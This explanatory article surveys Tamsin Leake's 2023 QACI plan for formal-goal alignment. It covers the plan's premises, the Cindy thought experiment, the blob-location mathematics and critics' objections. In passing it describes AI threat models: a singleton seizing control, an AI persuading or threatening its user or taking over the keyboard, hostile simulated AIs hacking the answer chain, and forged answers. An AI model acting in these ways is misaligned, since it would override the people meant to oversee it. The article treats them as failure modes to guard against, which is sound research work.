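# Tamsin Leake's 2023 status report on the QACI plan for AI alignment

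## What did the report say?

AI alignment is research on getting artificial intelligence to pursue the aims people intend for it, including once it is more capable than they are. Most alignment researchers study the systems that companies train. A smaller number work in agent foundations, which tries to describe goal-seeking agents in general mathematical terms, in the hope of knowing what a safe one would look like before anybody builds it. On 3 March 2023, Tamsin Leake, who works in agent foundations, posted a short status report, *state of my alignment research, and what needs work*, on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this research first appears.

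The post is informal, about a page long and entirely in lower case. Leake wrote it "notably for people who might want to join my efforts", and it closes with contact details and an offer of informal mentorship. Leake was also looking into founding an organization. Within about two months, in *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a non-profit of the same name, based in Europe, with the plan from the March post as its main agenda. Leake became its head of research.

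The plan is to build an AI that maximizes a formal goal, one stated entirely in mathematics, with no human words for the AI to interpret. Leake's candidate for that goal is QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval, pronounced "quashy").

### Why the goal is the hard part

A formal goal of this kind is a utility function. Such a function assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. For each action *a* open to it, an agent that maximizes the function *U* estimates how likely each outcome *w* would be, multiplies that probability by the outcome's number, and adds up the results:

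expected utility of *a* = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × *U*(*w*), summed over all outcomes *w*

It then takes the action with the highest total. It would choose an even chance of 10 or 0 over a sure outcome worth 4, because the even chance is worth 5 on average.

Nothing in this procedure protects what the function leaves out. If *U* counts only a factory's output, the agent will give up anything else in the world for a slightly better chance of one more unit. So whoever writes the function has to include everything that matters, in the right proportions, and people care about many things. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, happiness and truth. Nobody knows how to turn such a list into a formula, and for years many alignment researchers considered this the central difficulty of their field.

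*Complexity of value*, a reference page on the same site, explains the difficulty by contrasting values with truth-finding. An AI built to get correct answers on many different problems should pick up a general core of competence that also works on unfamiliar problems, much as humans worked out general relativity although no hunter-gatherer ever needed it. The complexity-of-value thesis is that norms have no such simple core. An AI trained to do good things in situations A, B and C may do the wrong thing in a very different situation D, because values have many independent parts and D may depend on one that never came up before.

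In *your terminal values are complex and not objective*, Leake grants that a person's model of their own values should start simple, like any other model, but holds that the values themselves are evidently much more complicated than the models people come up with. Terminal values are the things a person wants for their own sake, while instrumental values serve some further end. Leake argued in a comment elsewhere that only terminal values need to go into an AI's goal. Leake said that preferences about how to organize society, for example, ought to change over time, and concluded that they are instrumental and that something deeper governs how they should change. Leake added that real people's values drift and that people do not tell the two kinds apart very well.

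Under QACI, Leake proposes to derive the utility function from what a person would have answered if asked a different question, rather than from a list of what people value.

### The argument

Leake does not number the steps, but the case for the plan comes down to five premises.

1. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI makes itself more capable and uses the gain to improve itself further, is the likeliest route to catastrophe.
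2. Coordination is too hard, and AI capable of giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to overcome every rival, is close at hand.
3. So one organization, acting on its own, has to build an aligned singleton: a single agent with lasting control over the world's future, and with good aims.
4. The only kind of AI that Leake would trust to stay safe as its capability grows is one that maximizes a formal goal, given a goal whose pursuit really does lead to good worlds.
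5. QACI is the best candidate so far for that goal.

Leake does not argue for the first premise because the detailed thinking behind it seemed "potentially capability exfohazardous". An exfohazard is information that its holder thinks would do harm if it spread, and a good account of how an AI might improve itself could help somebody build one that does. Readers therefore have to take the threat model on trust or find support for it elsewhere. Leake has also suggested rules for this kind of secrecy. Under these rules, a researcher who learns of a hazard from a colleague should keep quiet about it unless they already knew of it or later discover it through their own work. Ideally the duty would vary by degree, so that someone who would have had the idea a week later would keep quiet for only a week, but Leake doubted how well that would work in practice.

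If the premise is right, people would get little warning and would die quickly, as Eliezer Yudkowsky has long described. But the same process might also help alignment researchers. If an AI can raise its own capability without human help, researchers only need to build a modest system with the right goal, and a way to keep that goal in place while the system improves itself, rather than build a superhuman system by hand. Leake believes this is possible.

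The post states the second premise in a single sentence, prefaced by "it seems to me", but Leake had said more about it before. Leake called the alternative to building a powerful aligned AI "sponge coordination", in which everyone working on AI agrees to build only systems as weak and as safe as a sponge. Leake did not think this was workable, and believed that the resources needed to destroy the world, on purpose or by accident, keep shrinking. If so, the number of people who would have to keep to the agreement grows every year.

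The third premise is an inference from the second. If the parties cannot agree to hold back, and the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage, the outcome depends on the first successful system's goals. The word "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used it for a world order with one decision-maker at the top. In a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Leake said that an AI reaching that position was the most likely outcome in any case, and agreed with critics that containing an AI as it becomes more intelligent would probably fail. Leake therefore works on what the AI will do once it is no longer contained. The post does not discuss whether one organization should try to build such an AI, or what others might do if they learned of the attempt.

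Leake comes closest to a full argument on the fourth premise. Alignment researchers use the phrase "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new kinds of problem but its good behaviour does not. A goal that the AI has learned from examples or from instructions in English is vulnerable to this, because a more capable system may find readings of the goal that its trainers never considered. A formal goal leaves nothing to interpret. If maximizing it leads to good worlds, Leake writes, more capability "only improves our odds". Leake claims this benefit only for a correct formal goal, and an AI would pursue a slightly mistaken one just as steadily. Leake also states the premise as a matter of personal confidence and does not prove that other designs must fail.

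The post calls this programme "formal alignment", though Leake's later name, "formal-goal alignment", is clearer. Its two parts are writing a formal goal whose pursuit leads to good outcomes and building an AI that pursues it. In the forum thread, Leake disagreed that the approach amounts to watching an AI for errors and correcting them. The plan is to write out the full utility function first and then "build a consequentialist that wants to maximize it", without training or conditioning the system into good behaviour along the way. A consequentialist here is an agent that chooses its actions by their results.

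Leake also prefers a formal goal because it would not have to refer to a concept in the AI's model of the world. Suppose the builders want an AI to care about human happiness. On the more usual approach, they have to make sure that the AI has an accurate model of the world, that the model contains a concept of happiness matching their own, and that the goal points at that concept and keeps pointing at it as the AI grows more capable and revises the model. Leake thinks this is very difficult, and that people would not have to do it for a self-improving AI with a formal goal, because the AI would improve its own model of the world in order to pursue the mathematics.

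The post offers little more than a description and some links for the fifth premise. Leake calls QACI "my current best shot" and likens it to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under that proposal, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, so its builders would not have to settle moral questions in advance. QACI would do something similar with one person from the AI's past, the user. Its goal would extend the user's thinking through as many simulated rounds as it took to solve alignment. Leake had described and begun to formalize this scheme in companion posts, and the report relies on them for any argument that QACI would work.

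### Leaving current models aside

The report had little to do with mainstream machine learning. Leake wrote that many people spend a lot of time confused about what current models would optimize for and how to control them. Leake's response was "i ignore these questions", and the report went straight to how one might build a powerful aligned agent.

This is partly a bet about time. Leake had argued earlier that people should align something other than present-day models if aligning those models is impossible or would take fifty years, while aligning something different might take as little as five. Leake offered these numbers as illustrations, not estimates. Companies built capable systems with machine learning, but it isn't guaranteed to be the fastest way to build ones that are also safe. Leake thought it made more sense to define "aligned" first and then design a system from scratch to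 meet that definition.

Two months after the report, Leake, posting as carado, set out the framework at greater length in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023). Its method is backchaining, which means starting from an at least remotely plausible story of how the world avoids disaster and working back to what somebody would have to do now. The method leaves out questions that play no part in the story. The theory of change gives "what is the shape of human values?" and "what does GPT4 want?" as examples of questions that Leake considered the wrong thing to think about. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its strongest language model, eleven days after Leake's March post.

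Leake claims in the report to be "not very confused about how to save the world". The claim covers only what Leake calls the top-level view, meaning which parts a solution needs and how they would fit together. In the same paragraph, Leake says that the plan will take a lot of work and that many implementation details are missing. Later in the post, Leake makes the slightly weaker claim of having "something like a plan". Leake seems to put more value on a general model of formal-goal alignment, which makes it possible to compare similar plans and move to a better one when it turns up. Anyone who wanted to help would do well to learn that model first.

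### What Leake asked for

The post lists four kinds of work, one of which is exploring other formal goals. Leake treats QACI as a local best guess and wants people to improve it step by step and to look for entirely different schemes that might be better.

Another is mathematics that QACI needs and does not yet have. The scheme describes the world with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the universe and gives shorter programs more weight. Such a program contains only the lowest level of physics, not files or people. Leake needed ways to locate a particular pattern of bits in it, to run a counterfactual (compute what would have happened if those bits were replaced with others), and to tell whether one pattern caused another.

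Leake also asked for more "true names". The term comes from a 2022 essay by John Wentworth, another agent foundations researcher, who used it for a mathematical definition that captures a concept so exactly that it holds up however hard anyone optimizes against it. In one of his examples, a secure device gives off a faint radio signal. If its designers make sure only that the signal has zero correlation with the data inside, an eavesdropper might still recover the data from subtler statistical patterns. If they make sure that the two have zero mutual information, a stricter measure from information theory, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the data from the signal. Mutual information is therefore the true name of what the designers cared about. Leake hoped that more definitions of this quality would make it easier to write down some formal goal. When announcing Orthogonal, Leake later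 wrote that the organization hoped to hire researchers for such work even where it did not bear directly on QACI.

The last request concerns formal inner alignment, which means getting an AI to maximize only the formal goal it is given. Leake warns that a powerful search for good actions might produce a component that has its own goal and takes over the system. Alignment researchers call such a component a mesa-optimizer or a demon.

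Leake addressed these requests to anyone interested, and linked to a separate post for people who feared they were not qualified. Leake was also wary of long preparation, and pointed out in a comment on career advice that people who expect transformative AI "within ten years" often plan as if it will arrive in the tenth year. They therefore set aside five years for study, even though by their own estimate it might arrive after one year.

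Leake added three problems to the list in answer to a question that another LessWrong user posted on 7 March 2023. They were how to avoid disaster before the AI is capable enough for its goal to work as intended, how precisely the mathematics has to capture our universe, and what formal language to write the goal in.

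## How would QACI turn one answer into a goal?

Leake first set out QACI in a short proposal, then retold it as a story because many readers found the proposal hard to follow. The story is about a user named Cindy, who understands the whole scheme from the start. Leake and Julia Persson, a colleague at Orthogonal, later wrote out the mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. There they still recommended the story to newcomers, but warned that it was "not entirely up to date".

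### Cindy's day

Cindy runs a program that generates one gigabyte of random data from her webcam and perhaps other sources. The program saves the data on her computer as the question file and shows it to her. She then has a fixed period, which Leake calls the interval, to read the file, think, and save an answer file. The interval was a day in the original proposal. A second program starts the AI only after the interval ends, and the AI then improves itself until it is superintelligent.

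The AI's goal concerns a day that never happened. Suppose the question file had contained the sentence "what should the utility function be?", with enough spaces after it to fill the gigabyte. Cindy would have read it, worked on it and saved a different answer. Write QACI(*q*) for the answer the world would have contained if the text *q* had stood in the question file. The goal is then:

maximize *U*, where *U* is the value of the expression QACI("what should the utility function be?")

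Cindy's answer has to be a mathematical expression, and *U* is the utility function that expression evaluates to. The AI cannot look *U* up, so it is like someone who has bet on a very distant digit of pi, which has a definite value that nobody has computed. It guesses at *U* and improves its guesses by studying the world. In the story, it works out that the answer would have come from a human in a particular room, and it scans Cindy's brain to learn more about her. The original proposal allows rough guesses instead of a detailed simulation wherever more detail is not worth the computing time. Leake hopes the AI will be careful in the meantime, because whatever Cindy would have chosen, she probably would not have wanted the AI to cause a lot of damage.

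The AI uses the two real files to work out which thing in the world is Cindy, not as a training example. One commenter under the story objected that a single round of question and answer reveals very little about a brain, especially when the question is noise. Leake replied that the AI does not learn what Cindy is like from the files. Once it has used them to identify her, it can learn about her by any means, including asking her. Elsewhere in the thread, the files are called "coordinates".

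Random data suits this purpose. A gigabyte is eight billion bits, so the chance that another gigabyte of noise matches Cindy's is one in 2 to the power of eight billion. Leake calls such a string of bits a blob and expects it to exist only on Cindy's computer, although locating it there mathematically, defining the counterfactual and keeping out forgeries are hard problems. If Cindy finds gibberish in the file, she can tell that she is living through the real day, but if she finds a readable question, she is inside one of the AI's hypotheses and should start working on an answer.

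### Why the interval lies in the past

If an AI's goal depended on a reply that a living person had yet to give, the AI would have a reason to influence that reply, whether by persuading the person, threatening them or taking over the keyboard. Cindy's interval ends before the AI starts, so nothing the AI does can change what she would have written. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a later piece written as a conversation between characters from the anime, Leake builds this order into the mathematics by using a further blob to identify the AI and requiring that blob to come causally after the user's answer.

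The AI might also try to word the question to get a convenient answer. To prevent this, Leake proposes that the builders fix the first question in advance and the user write all the later ones. The AI also wouldn't gain anything by rigging its own simulation of Cindy. Its goal is the answer she really would have given, so a rigged simulation would only give it a false belief about that answer.

The original proposal makes an exception for "weird acausal stuff", meaning influence through prediction rather than cause and effect. In a discussion of an earlier scheme by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, a reader had worried that an AI might influence an imagined human in this way and get a goal that was easy to maximize. The reply was that the AI has no control over a process that does not respond to it. In QACI, that defence depends partly on Cindy having the discipline not to respond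 to the AI, since she knows about it and has plenty of time to think about what it might do.

One of the characters in the dialogue objects that tying the goal to a past Cindy would also freeze her values on the day of the interval. Leake answers that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which people can keep reflecting on their values and decide which ones they endorse, rather than for particular things they happened to like that week. That would fix only the user's standards for how values may change. Leake thinks people do want those fixed, since few would want to be able to become someone who wishes for everybody to suffer.

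### From one day to a long reflection

Nobody expects Cindy to solve alignment in a day. She does not have to, because the expression she returns may itself contain a call to QACI. On the first simulated day she might save something like this:

QACI("first iteration: here are my guesses so far, followed by some ideas")

To evaluate that expression, the AI has to work out what Cindy would have answered if she had found *that* text in the question file. This second Cindy wakes up on the same morning with the same memories, but she has her predecessor's notes. She can add to them and return another call, and the calls can nest to any depth. The chain ends when a Cindy returns a utility function that needs no further call. The original proposal gets the same result with a loop that passes each answer on, word for word, until one opens with an agreed phrase announcing that the final answer follows.

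Every Cindy lives through the same day, so only the text builds up from round to round. But Leake points out that the text can be a computer program, so successive Cindys could develop software to organize what earlier ones left behind. A Cindy can also use calculations far beyond any real computer by returning an expression that performs the calculation and passes the result to the next Cindy. The chain is a definition that nobody has to run, so it stays exact however much computation it involves, though the AI may have to guess the result.

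The rounds need not form a single chain either. In one of Leake's examples, a user asks fifty separate chains to consider the same question, each starting from a different prompt, and then asks one more chain to compare their results. The original proposal also suggests longer intervals, or intervals for many people who could work on alignment together. By the time of the dialogue, the interval had grown to about a week, and the user's final answer scored the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds. An Orthogonal researcher explained in a comment that a weaker system could then produce something modest, such as readable advice on how to get through the most dangerous period.

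### Where the idea came from

Leake took the idea of a user in the past from PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. An AI following PreDCA would search its model of the universe for the agent that caused it to exist, check that this agent was the intended human, infer the agent's utility function and maximize it. Leake doubted that the mathematics would reliably pick out the part of the user's mind that people would want the AI to serve, and worried that the search might settle on a nearby fly or on evolution. QACI has the AI look for a string of bits, which is easier to define than an agent. It also has the user work out a utility function, instead of inferring one from what the user is like, which is why it needs the long chain of reflection.

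That chain resembles HCH, Christiano's idea of a human who answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* contrasts HCH with a simpler arrangement. Let H be a person with a limited time to work on a problem *x*. Three rounds of iteration look like this:

H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

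With iteration, the innermost H starts from nothing and passes a partial answer outwards. The number in each call is how many rounds remain. With recursion, each H can ask other copies smaller questions while it works, and HCH is the case with no limit on the number of calls. The simplest form of QACI is iteration, because Cindy leaves notes for a successor and never hears back. One commenter under the story called the scheme a minor variation on HCH with much the same problems. Another replied that putting the interval in the past made a real difference, since an AI cannot tamper with the past.

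QACI is closer still to the scheme in Christiano (2012), *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a description of how to find the right goal instead of the goal itself. Christiano's version takes an emulation of a human brain, places it in an imaginary environment with enormous computing resources, and adopts whatever values the emulation eventually settles on. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control an AI, but knew of no earlier precisely specified goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restriction. Leake's main change is to specify the person using two files on a computer and a counterfactual instead of a brain emulation.

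### Accidents and shared mistakes

Rare events have many chances to happen in a very long chain. The commenter who compared QACI to HCH imagined that, millions of rounds in, one Cindy goes for a walk and gets hit by a truck, and another drops a coffee cup on the keyboard. The AI might interpret the resulting gibberish as mathematics and maximize it.

Suppose each round has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, and one failure ruins everything after it. The chance of getting through a million rounds without a failure is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37%.

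Leake's reply was to put a thousand slightly different versions of each question to a thousand Cindys, throw out missing or garbled answers, and pass on the rest. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million risk of failing, the chance that all thousand fail in the same round is one in 10 to the power of 6,000. The questions have to differ because Leake treats the whole process as deterministic, so identical Cindys with identical questions would all have the same accident. In the dialogue, a further check skips any answer that does not evaluate to mathematics of the right kind. A typing slip that still made mathematical sense would pass that check, but the other copies' answers could expose it. The process is most vulnerable at the beginning, when a single Cindy has to set all this up.

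In the dialogue, Leake offers redundancy as the remedy for both trucks and runaway ideas, but it works much better against trucks, because copies don't help with mistakes they share. If the one-in-a-million failure is an argument that would mislead Cindy wherever she met it, all thousand copies fall for it together, and the risk over a million rounds is 63% again. An idea lasts through the chain of notes if each Cindy passes it on, and she may pass on a persuasive error as readily as a good argument. Leake concedes that strange ideas could take over the Cindys, and answers only that this seems unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

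Cindy's state of mind matters too. A character in the dialogue asks whether the user might go mad on realizing they exist only inside an AI's hypothesis. Leake's spokeswoman replies that some people, including herself, understand the situation well enough to carry on and do the right thing. If so, the builders have to choose such a person, because a thousand copies of someone who can't cope wouldn't help.

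The choice of user also determines whose judgement the AI gets. In a separate online discussion of QACI, a sceptic asked whether Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who went to prison for fraud, had bad values or only reasoned badly about good ones. A defender of the plan was 60% confident that nearly everybody would reach much the same values if they were rational enough, and added that the likely users were alignment researchers, who tend to be altruistic. The sceptic replied that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before the disaster. The sceptic did not even trust their own extrapolated values, because someone who holds "the keys to the universe" may want different things than they would in ordinary life. Cindy would be in that position in every round. Using intervals for many people, as in Leake's original proposal, would make the outcome depend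 less on one person's character, though they could still share the blind spots of their profession.

### A hostile AI inside the simulation

Cindy's simulated world contains other people, and some of them may be building AI. The same commenter imagined one of these people producing a paperclip maximizer, the field's stock example of a powerful AI with a worthless goal. In this scenario, the maximizer realizes that it is in a simulation, takes over the answer file, and tells the real AI to make paperclips.

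Here the thousand copies could make things worse, because a hostile AI, unlike a dead Cindy, can write an answer designed to corrupt whoever reads it next. Suppose, again as an illustration, that such an AI appears in one simulated day out of a billion and that one appearance is enough to corrupt the process. A million rounds with one Cindy each carry a risk of about 0.1%. With a thousand Cindys in each round, the process simulates a billion days and the risk rises to 63%.

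Leake wondered whether copies checking one another might help, then conceded that they probably would not, since the hostile AI could "just hack the cindy's". The remaining option was to hope that no such AI appears on any simulated day. There is some basis for this hope, because every round replays the same interval and the AI would have to appear before it ended. A shorter interval is therefore safer, but it gives Cindy less time to think. In the later dialogue, Leake still lists protection against such an AI among the problems to be solved.

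### Can Cindy solve it at all?

Another commenter questioned whether Cindy would ever find the answer, even with unlimited rounds, since each morning she has forgotten everything except what fits into the file. Others replied that a gigabyte holds about a billion letters, or more with compression, and that in unlimited time somebody will find a solution if a human-level intelligence can solve alignment. The person who made that argument admitted that this condition was "doing a lot of work".

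Cindy is limited more by the length of the day than by the size of the file. Reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours, she could get through about 240,000 words, roughly 1/700 of a full gigabyte, with no time left to think. Ought likewise says of iteration that notes help only if the next person can read them in the time available. Cindy can use a vast library and software that finds the right page, but no Cindy can have studied a subject for longer than one interval. Even with unlimited time overall, some Cindy has to recognize the right solution when she sees it. The scheme therefore depends heavily on whether alignment research can be divided into pieces that one person can learn, extend and check within an interval. One commenter thought that six months with the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours with one person, but would make some of the other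 problems worse.

### What happens to the simulated people

If the AI simulates Cindy in enough detail, the simulated Cindys may be conscious, and ending each simulation may amount to killing someone. The commenter who raised this problem suggested that the AI could save them to disk and let them live in the good future. Leake agreed and added that the AI could recompute them afterwards, since the process is deterministic. If Leake were the user, those deaths would be "not a big deal compared to an increased chance of saving the world".

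A user can accept that bargain for their own copies but not for everybody else in the simulated world, and restoring people later does not undo whatever they suffered during the simulation. The original proposal answers more generally that a properly designed AI would care about what happens inside its own computations as much as about anything else, so a good goal would cover the people the AI simulates. But the AI may have to run some of those simulations to find out what its goal is, and until then it can only use its guesses about that goal to decide how to treat the people in them.

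### Does morality fit into a formula?

A commenter on Leake's account of the theory of change objected to putting morality into mathematics at all. The commenter said their own moral judgement relied on a fuzzy recognition of features that no simple formula could capture, and asked why a formula that could not guide their own decisions should work for an AI.

QACI's formula leaves the moral judgement to Cindy. In the same thread, an Orthogonal researcher made a similar point about diamonds, a standard test case for stating a goal in terms of physics. The researcher thought defining diamonds exactly would be harder than pointing to data connected with a human. If the human in the interval wanted as many diamonds as possible, QACI would pursue diamonds.

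The objection applies again at the end of the chain, when one of the Cindys has to write down a function. She could avoid reducing her values to a formula by returning a function that shows each possible outcome to further simulated Cindys and uses their ratings. One version of the original proposal works much like this, using a chain of queries to settle each decision the AI makes. This approach would preserve Cindy's fuzzy judgement, but every rating would depend on another round of simulated deliberation, with the same risks of error and takeover.

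## Can mathematics point to the right person and the right moment?

QACI(*q*) stands for the answer Cindy would have saved if the text *q* had been in her question file. A formal goal can't contain the words "Cindy" or "file", so it has to find a particular string of bits inside a program that computes a universe, swap it for another string, and read off what Cindy then writes. Leake calls the first step "blob location".

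A unique piece of data is easier to define than a diamond or a person, and it depends less on how physics works. An Orthogonal researcher argued in the comments on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* that its definition is therefore more likely to still hold if the AI changes its picture of the world.

### Weighing universes and places

Solomonoff induction weights candidate universes with a simplicity prior. In the usual version, a program *L* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^−*L*, so each extra bit halves the weight.

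QACI also assigns a weight to each possible way of finding a file within a universe. A location is a program that takes in the state of the universe and outputs the file, so it has to encode where the computer is, how its memory stores bits, and when to look. A program could instead ignore the universe and print the file from its own code, but it would have to contain all eight billion random bits, which would give it a weight of about 2^−8,000,000,000. A program that looks in the right place can be far shorter and so gets far more weight, which is a good reason to make the file so large and random.

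But the same rule can favour a fake. If somebody stages a fake question and answer, and a program can find them with 10 fewer bits than it takes to find the real ones, the fake gets 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight.

In *QACI*, a post on blob location, Leake pictured the result as a list of weighted guesses, such as a 40% chance that the blob is here and a 25% chance that it is there. Each guess comes with its own way of inserting a different blob. Leake wanted to keep only the guesses in which the question causally precedes the answer and the answer causally precedes the AI.

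### The first sketch

Leake first attempted this in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which relies on a "carver", a function that takes a universe and a known file and returns the ways of splitting that universe into the file and everything else. Each split comes with a function that extracts a file from the same place in any other universe, and another that combines a different file with everything else. The sketch carves out both the real question and the real answer. To ask a new question, it inserts the new text in the question's place and extracts whatever is now in the answer's place.

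The four functions share one simplicity weight, which favours functions that resemble one another, as they should if both files are on the same laptop. The sketch doesn't penalise "everything else" for its size. Leake expected most carvings to return garbage once the universe had changed, and hoped that the few good ones would agree often enough to stand out. The sketch also caps the score that any carving can give to one of the AI's possible actions, so a broken carving can't outweigh the others by returning an enormous number. However, it doesn't require the two files to come before the AI.

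### The 2023 definition

Leake and Persson split the state of a universe at one moment instead of the whole universe. A decoding program *f* separates the state into the blob and a remainder called τ (tau), and a paired re-encoding program *g* combines τ with any blob of the same length.

For example, a universe of eight bits might be in the state 01101110, with the blob 101 in the third to fifth places. The decoder returns 101 and the remainder, 01 and 110. *g* takes 000 and that remainder and returns 01000110.

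The definition requires *f* to recover exactly any blob that *g* inserts. This test is too weak by itself. Suppose *g* also flips every bit of the remainder whenever the new blob begins with 0, and *f* flips them back when it decodes. The pair passes, but inserting 000 now gives 10000001, which changes every bit outside the blob. In our universe, such a pair would give Cindy a new question but also scramble her and everything around her.

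Leake and Persson therefore weigh each pair. In simplified notation, which leaves out the conditions on which pairs qualify, the formula is:

weight of (*f*, *g*) = *K*(*f*, *g*) × *δ*(*ω*) × average over *b*′ of [ *S*(*ω*, *ω*′) ÷ (*R*f + *R*g) ]

- *K*(*f*, *g*) is the simplicity weight of the two programs together.
- *ω* (omega) is a state of the universe in which *f* finds the real blob.
- *δ*(*ω*) (delta) is the weight of that state among the possible futures of the search's starting point. It tends to fall as the state gets further away in time.
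- *b*′ is a replacement blob, and the average covers every blob of the right length.
- *ω*′ is the altered state that *g* produces from *b*′ and τ.
- *S*(*ω*, *ω*′) measures how much past the real and altered states have in common.
- *R*f and *R*g are the numbers of computing steps that *f* and *g* take on the altered state. Dividing by them counts against programs that get their result through a huge calculation.

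*S* is a sum over earlier states of the universe, in which each state counts according to how strongly it leads to both *ω* and *ω*′. A state that leads to the real morning with weight 0.2 and to the altered morning with weight 0.1 contributes 0.02 times its own weight. A state that cannot lead to the altered morning contributes nothing, so a scrambled world should score very low.

The shared past makes most sense if the question file comes from quantum randomness. On the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch. Leake suggested in *QACI* that inserting a new question might then mean finding the branch where the random data came out as that text. With a deterministic source, the two histories would have to differ from an earlier point.

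The definition makes four searches of this kind, for the question, the answer and two "observation" blobs that identify our world. All four can share one piece of information, such as how to read a certain laptop's memory. If that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the date and memory range for each search take another 100, four separate descriptions would need 4,400 bits. Sharing would reduce the total to 1,400.

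The first observation dates from before the question, and the second from after the question but before the AI starts. Leake and Persson suggest filling the observations with an explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a language model, and a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet. Leake considered letting the shared information draw on the observations too, but rejected this because a program could then return Wikipedia as a constant without finding it in the world.

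### Finding an answer that nobody has seen

The AI has no copy of Cindy's counterfactual answer to search for. The early sketch avoided this problem by looking where the real answer had been. The 2023 version looks for any string with the right signature, without using the real answer. Without signatures, a long run of zeros might count as an answer because it is easy to find. The cryptographic signing, which one LessWrong reader called "a very unorthodox choice" and could not see any use for, is meant to rule out such strings.

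The signature is a hash, a fixed-length string that a function computes from some input, in this case the answer together with the counterfactual question. It is 2^31 bits long, about a quarter of a gigabyte. Leake and Persson require that people outside the AI be able to compute the hash, but that the AI be unable to compute it by any trick. Computing it must also take more time than the correct *f* and *g* have, so that these programs have to find the signature in the world. They suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to classical ones, but they do not construct such a function.

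In ordinary cryptography, only the holder of a secret key can sign. QACI's signature uses no secret key, so anyone who can compute the hash can sign a forged answer. A valid signature is good evidence that somebody made the string on purpose, but it doesn't show that Cindy made it.

In the simulated world, as in the real one, a program starts an AI after Cindy saves her answer, and that AI or a later one could fill its surroundings with forged signed answers. Leake's original causal order would rule these out because the answer had to precede the AI. The 2023 formula checks only that the second observation comes after the question. To select the answer, it relies on favoring earlier states. Each pair *f* and *g* counts only the states with the highest *δ* among those where that pair locates the blob, and those should be the earliest.

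A forger can get around this by making a file that a different, simpler pair of programs finds. In the proposed physics, *δ* falls roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a forgery made 1,000 days after the question gets about a millionth of the weight of an answer made after one day. But Leake and Persson suggest a simplicity weight of roughly 4^−*L* for a description of length *L*, which is steeper than the usual one. There are 2^*L* strings of length *L*, so weights of 2^−*L* for all of them would add up to infinity, and squaring the weight prevents that. A description 10 bits shorter therefore gets about a million times the weight, which would cancel nearly three years of delay, other things being equal.

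### Noise and impostors

*QACI* distinguishes naive mislocations, which return garbled results by accident, from adversarial ones, which an intelligent agent arranges. Leake hopes the naive ones will average out, but whether they do depends on how the weight is spread.

Suppose the correct location has 1% of the weight and scores one action a full point higher than another, which adds 0.01 to the difference between their totals. Junk locations have the other 99% and score each action 0 or 1 at random. With a million equally weighted junk locations, their effect on the difference would typically be about 0.0007, so the correct location would determine which action scores higher. With only a hundred, their effect would typically be about 0.07, which would outweigh the correct location. A simplicity prior makes the second case more of a concern, because it concentrates weight on a few short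 programs. The AI also searches a vast number of actions for the highest-scoring one, so it may find one that happens to score well at the junk locations.

In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, Leake lists another source of noise: arbitrary details of how the mathematics encodes programs could determine most of the result. As a partial remedy, Leake has the user compare two actions instead of scoring each one, then compare them again in reverse order. A preference that stays the same in both orders is more likely to be real.

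After the 2023 version locates the question and the observations, it scales up the weights of the resulting scoring functions until they sum to one, so that an answer that is hard to find still counts in full. This creates another weakness, because the same step scales up junk if the search misses Cindy and finds only that.

Averaging does not protect against an adversary whose fakes all favour the same action. Leake wanted the scheme to hold up even if an AI filled nearly everything it could reach with fake intervals designed to be as easy to locate as possible. That AI might be on Earth or elsewhere. A commenter under the Cindy story pointed out that a large enough multiverse contains a Cindy for any string of random data, and perhaps also aliens who fake the whole scene for every possible string. Leake was "not confident either" that random data would stop them, and suggested using cryptography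 to tie the answer to a unique random key.

The later signature does not do this, since it depends only on the answer and the question. The observation blobs help more, because a faker also has to reproduce Wikipedia and the AI's code. However, aliens who simulated the whole Earth would have both.

The early sketch also mentions "demons in the solomonoff prior". A short program can compute a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. If those beings realize that someone elsewhere is using their universe as a hypothesis, they might arrange things there to influence that person's conclusions. Leake tends to favour solutions to this problem from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and hoped the user could work out the right one during the interval. Leake also thought the sketch might fail in simpler ways first.

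As a possible defence, Leake and Persson also suggest using Rose to combine the scoring functions from different locations, instead of averaging them. Rose is a bargaining rule by a researcher known as Diffractor and is meant to leave less room for threats. They mark both averaging and Rose as provisional. Neither helps if the formula gives Cindy too little weight to begin with.

### Are these the right counterfactuals?

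Even a perfect pointer to Cindy's file would not define what it means for the file to have been different. In the comments on the Cindy story, alignment researcher Abram Demski called counterfactuals under-defined and warned that QACI would rely on increasingly weird ones. It would already be strange for a file of random webcam data to contain a readable question, and later rounds require it to contain the notes of a Cindy who never existed.

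Leake replied that the counterfactuals might be defined wrongly but would not be under-defined, because the mathematics would produce some result for every question. Leake added that the AI's early guesses about that result were a separate problem. Demski answered that the worry was about the mathematics itself, and that Leake's other posts seemed to rely on machinery that neither of them thought existed yet. Leake agreed that some of it still had to be worked out.

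Demski preferred an AI that stays uncertain about which kind of counterfactual is correct and is guided by its estimate of how people would want it to reason. Leake thought accuracy was enough, and that building human intentions into this part of the reasoning would be "difficult and wonky".

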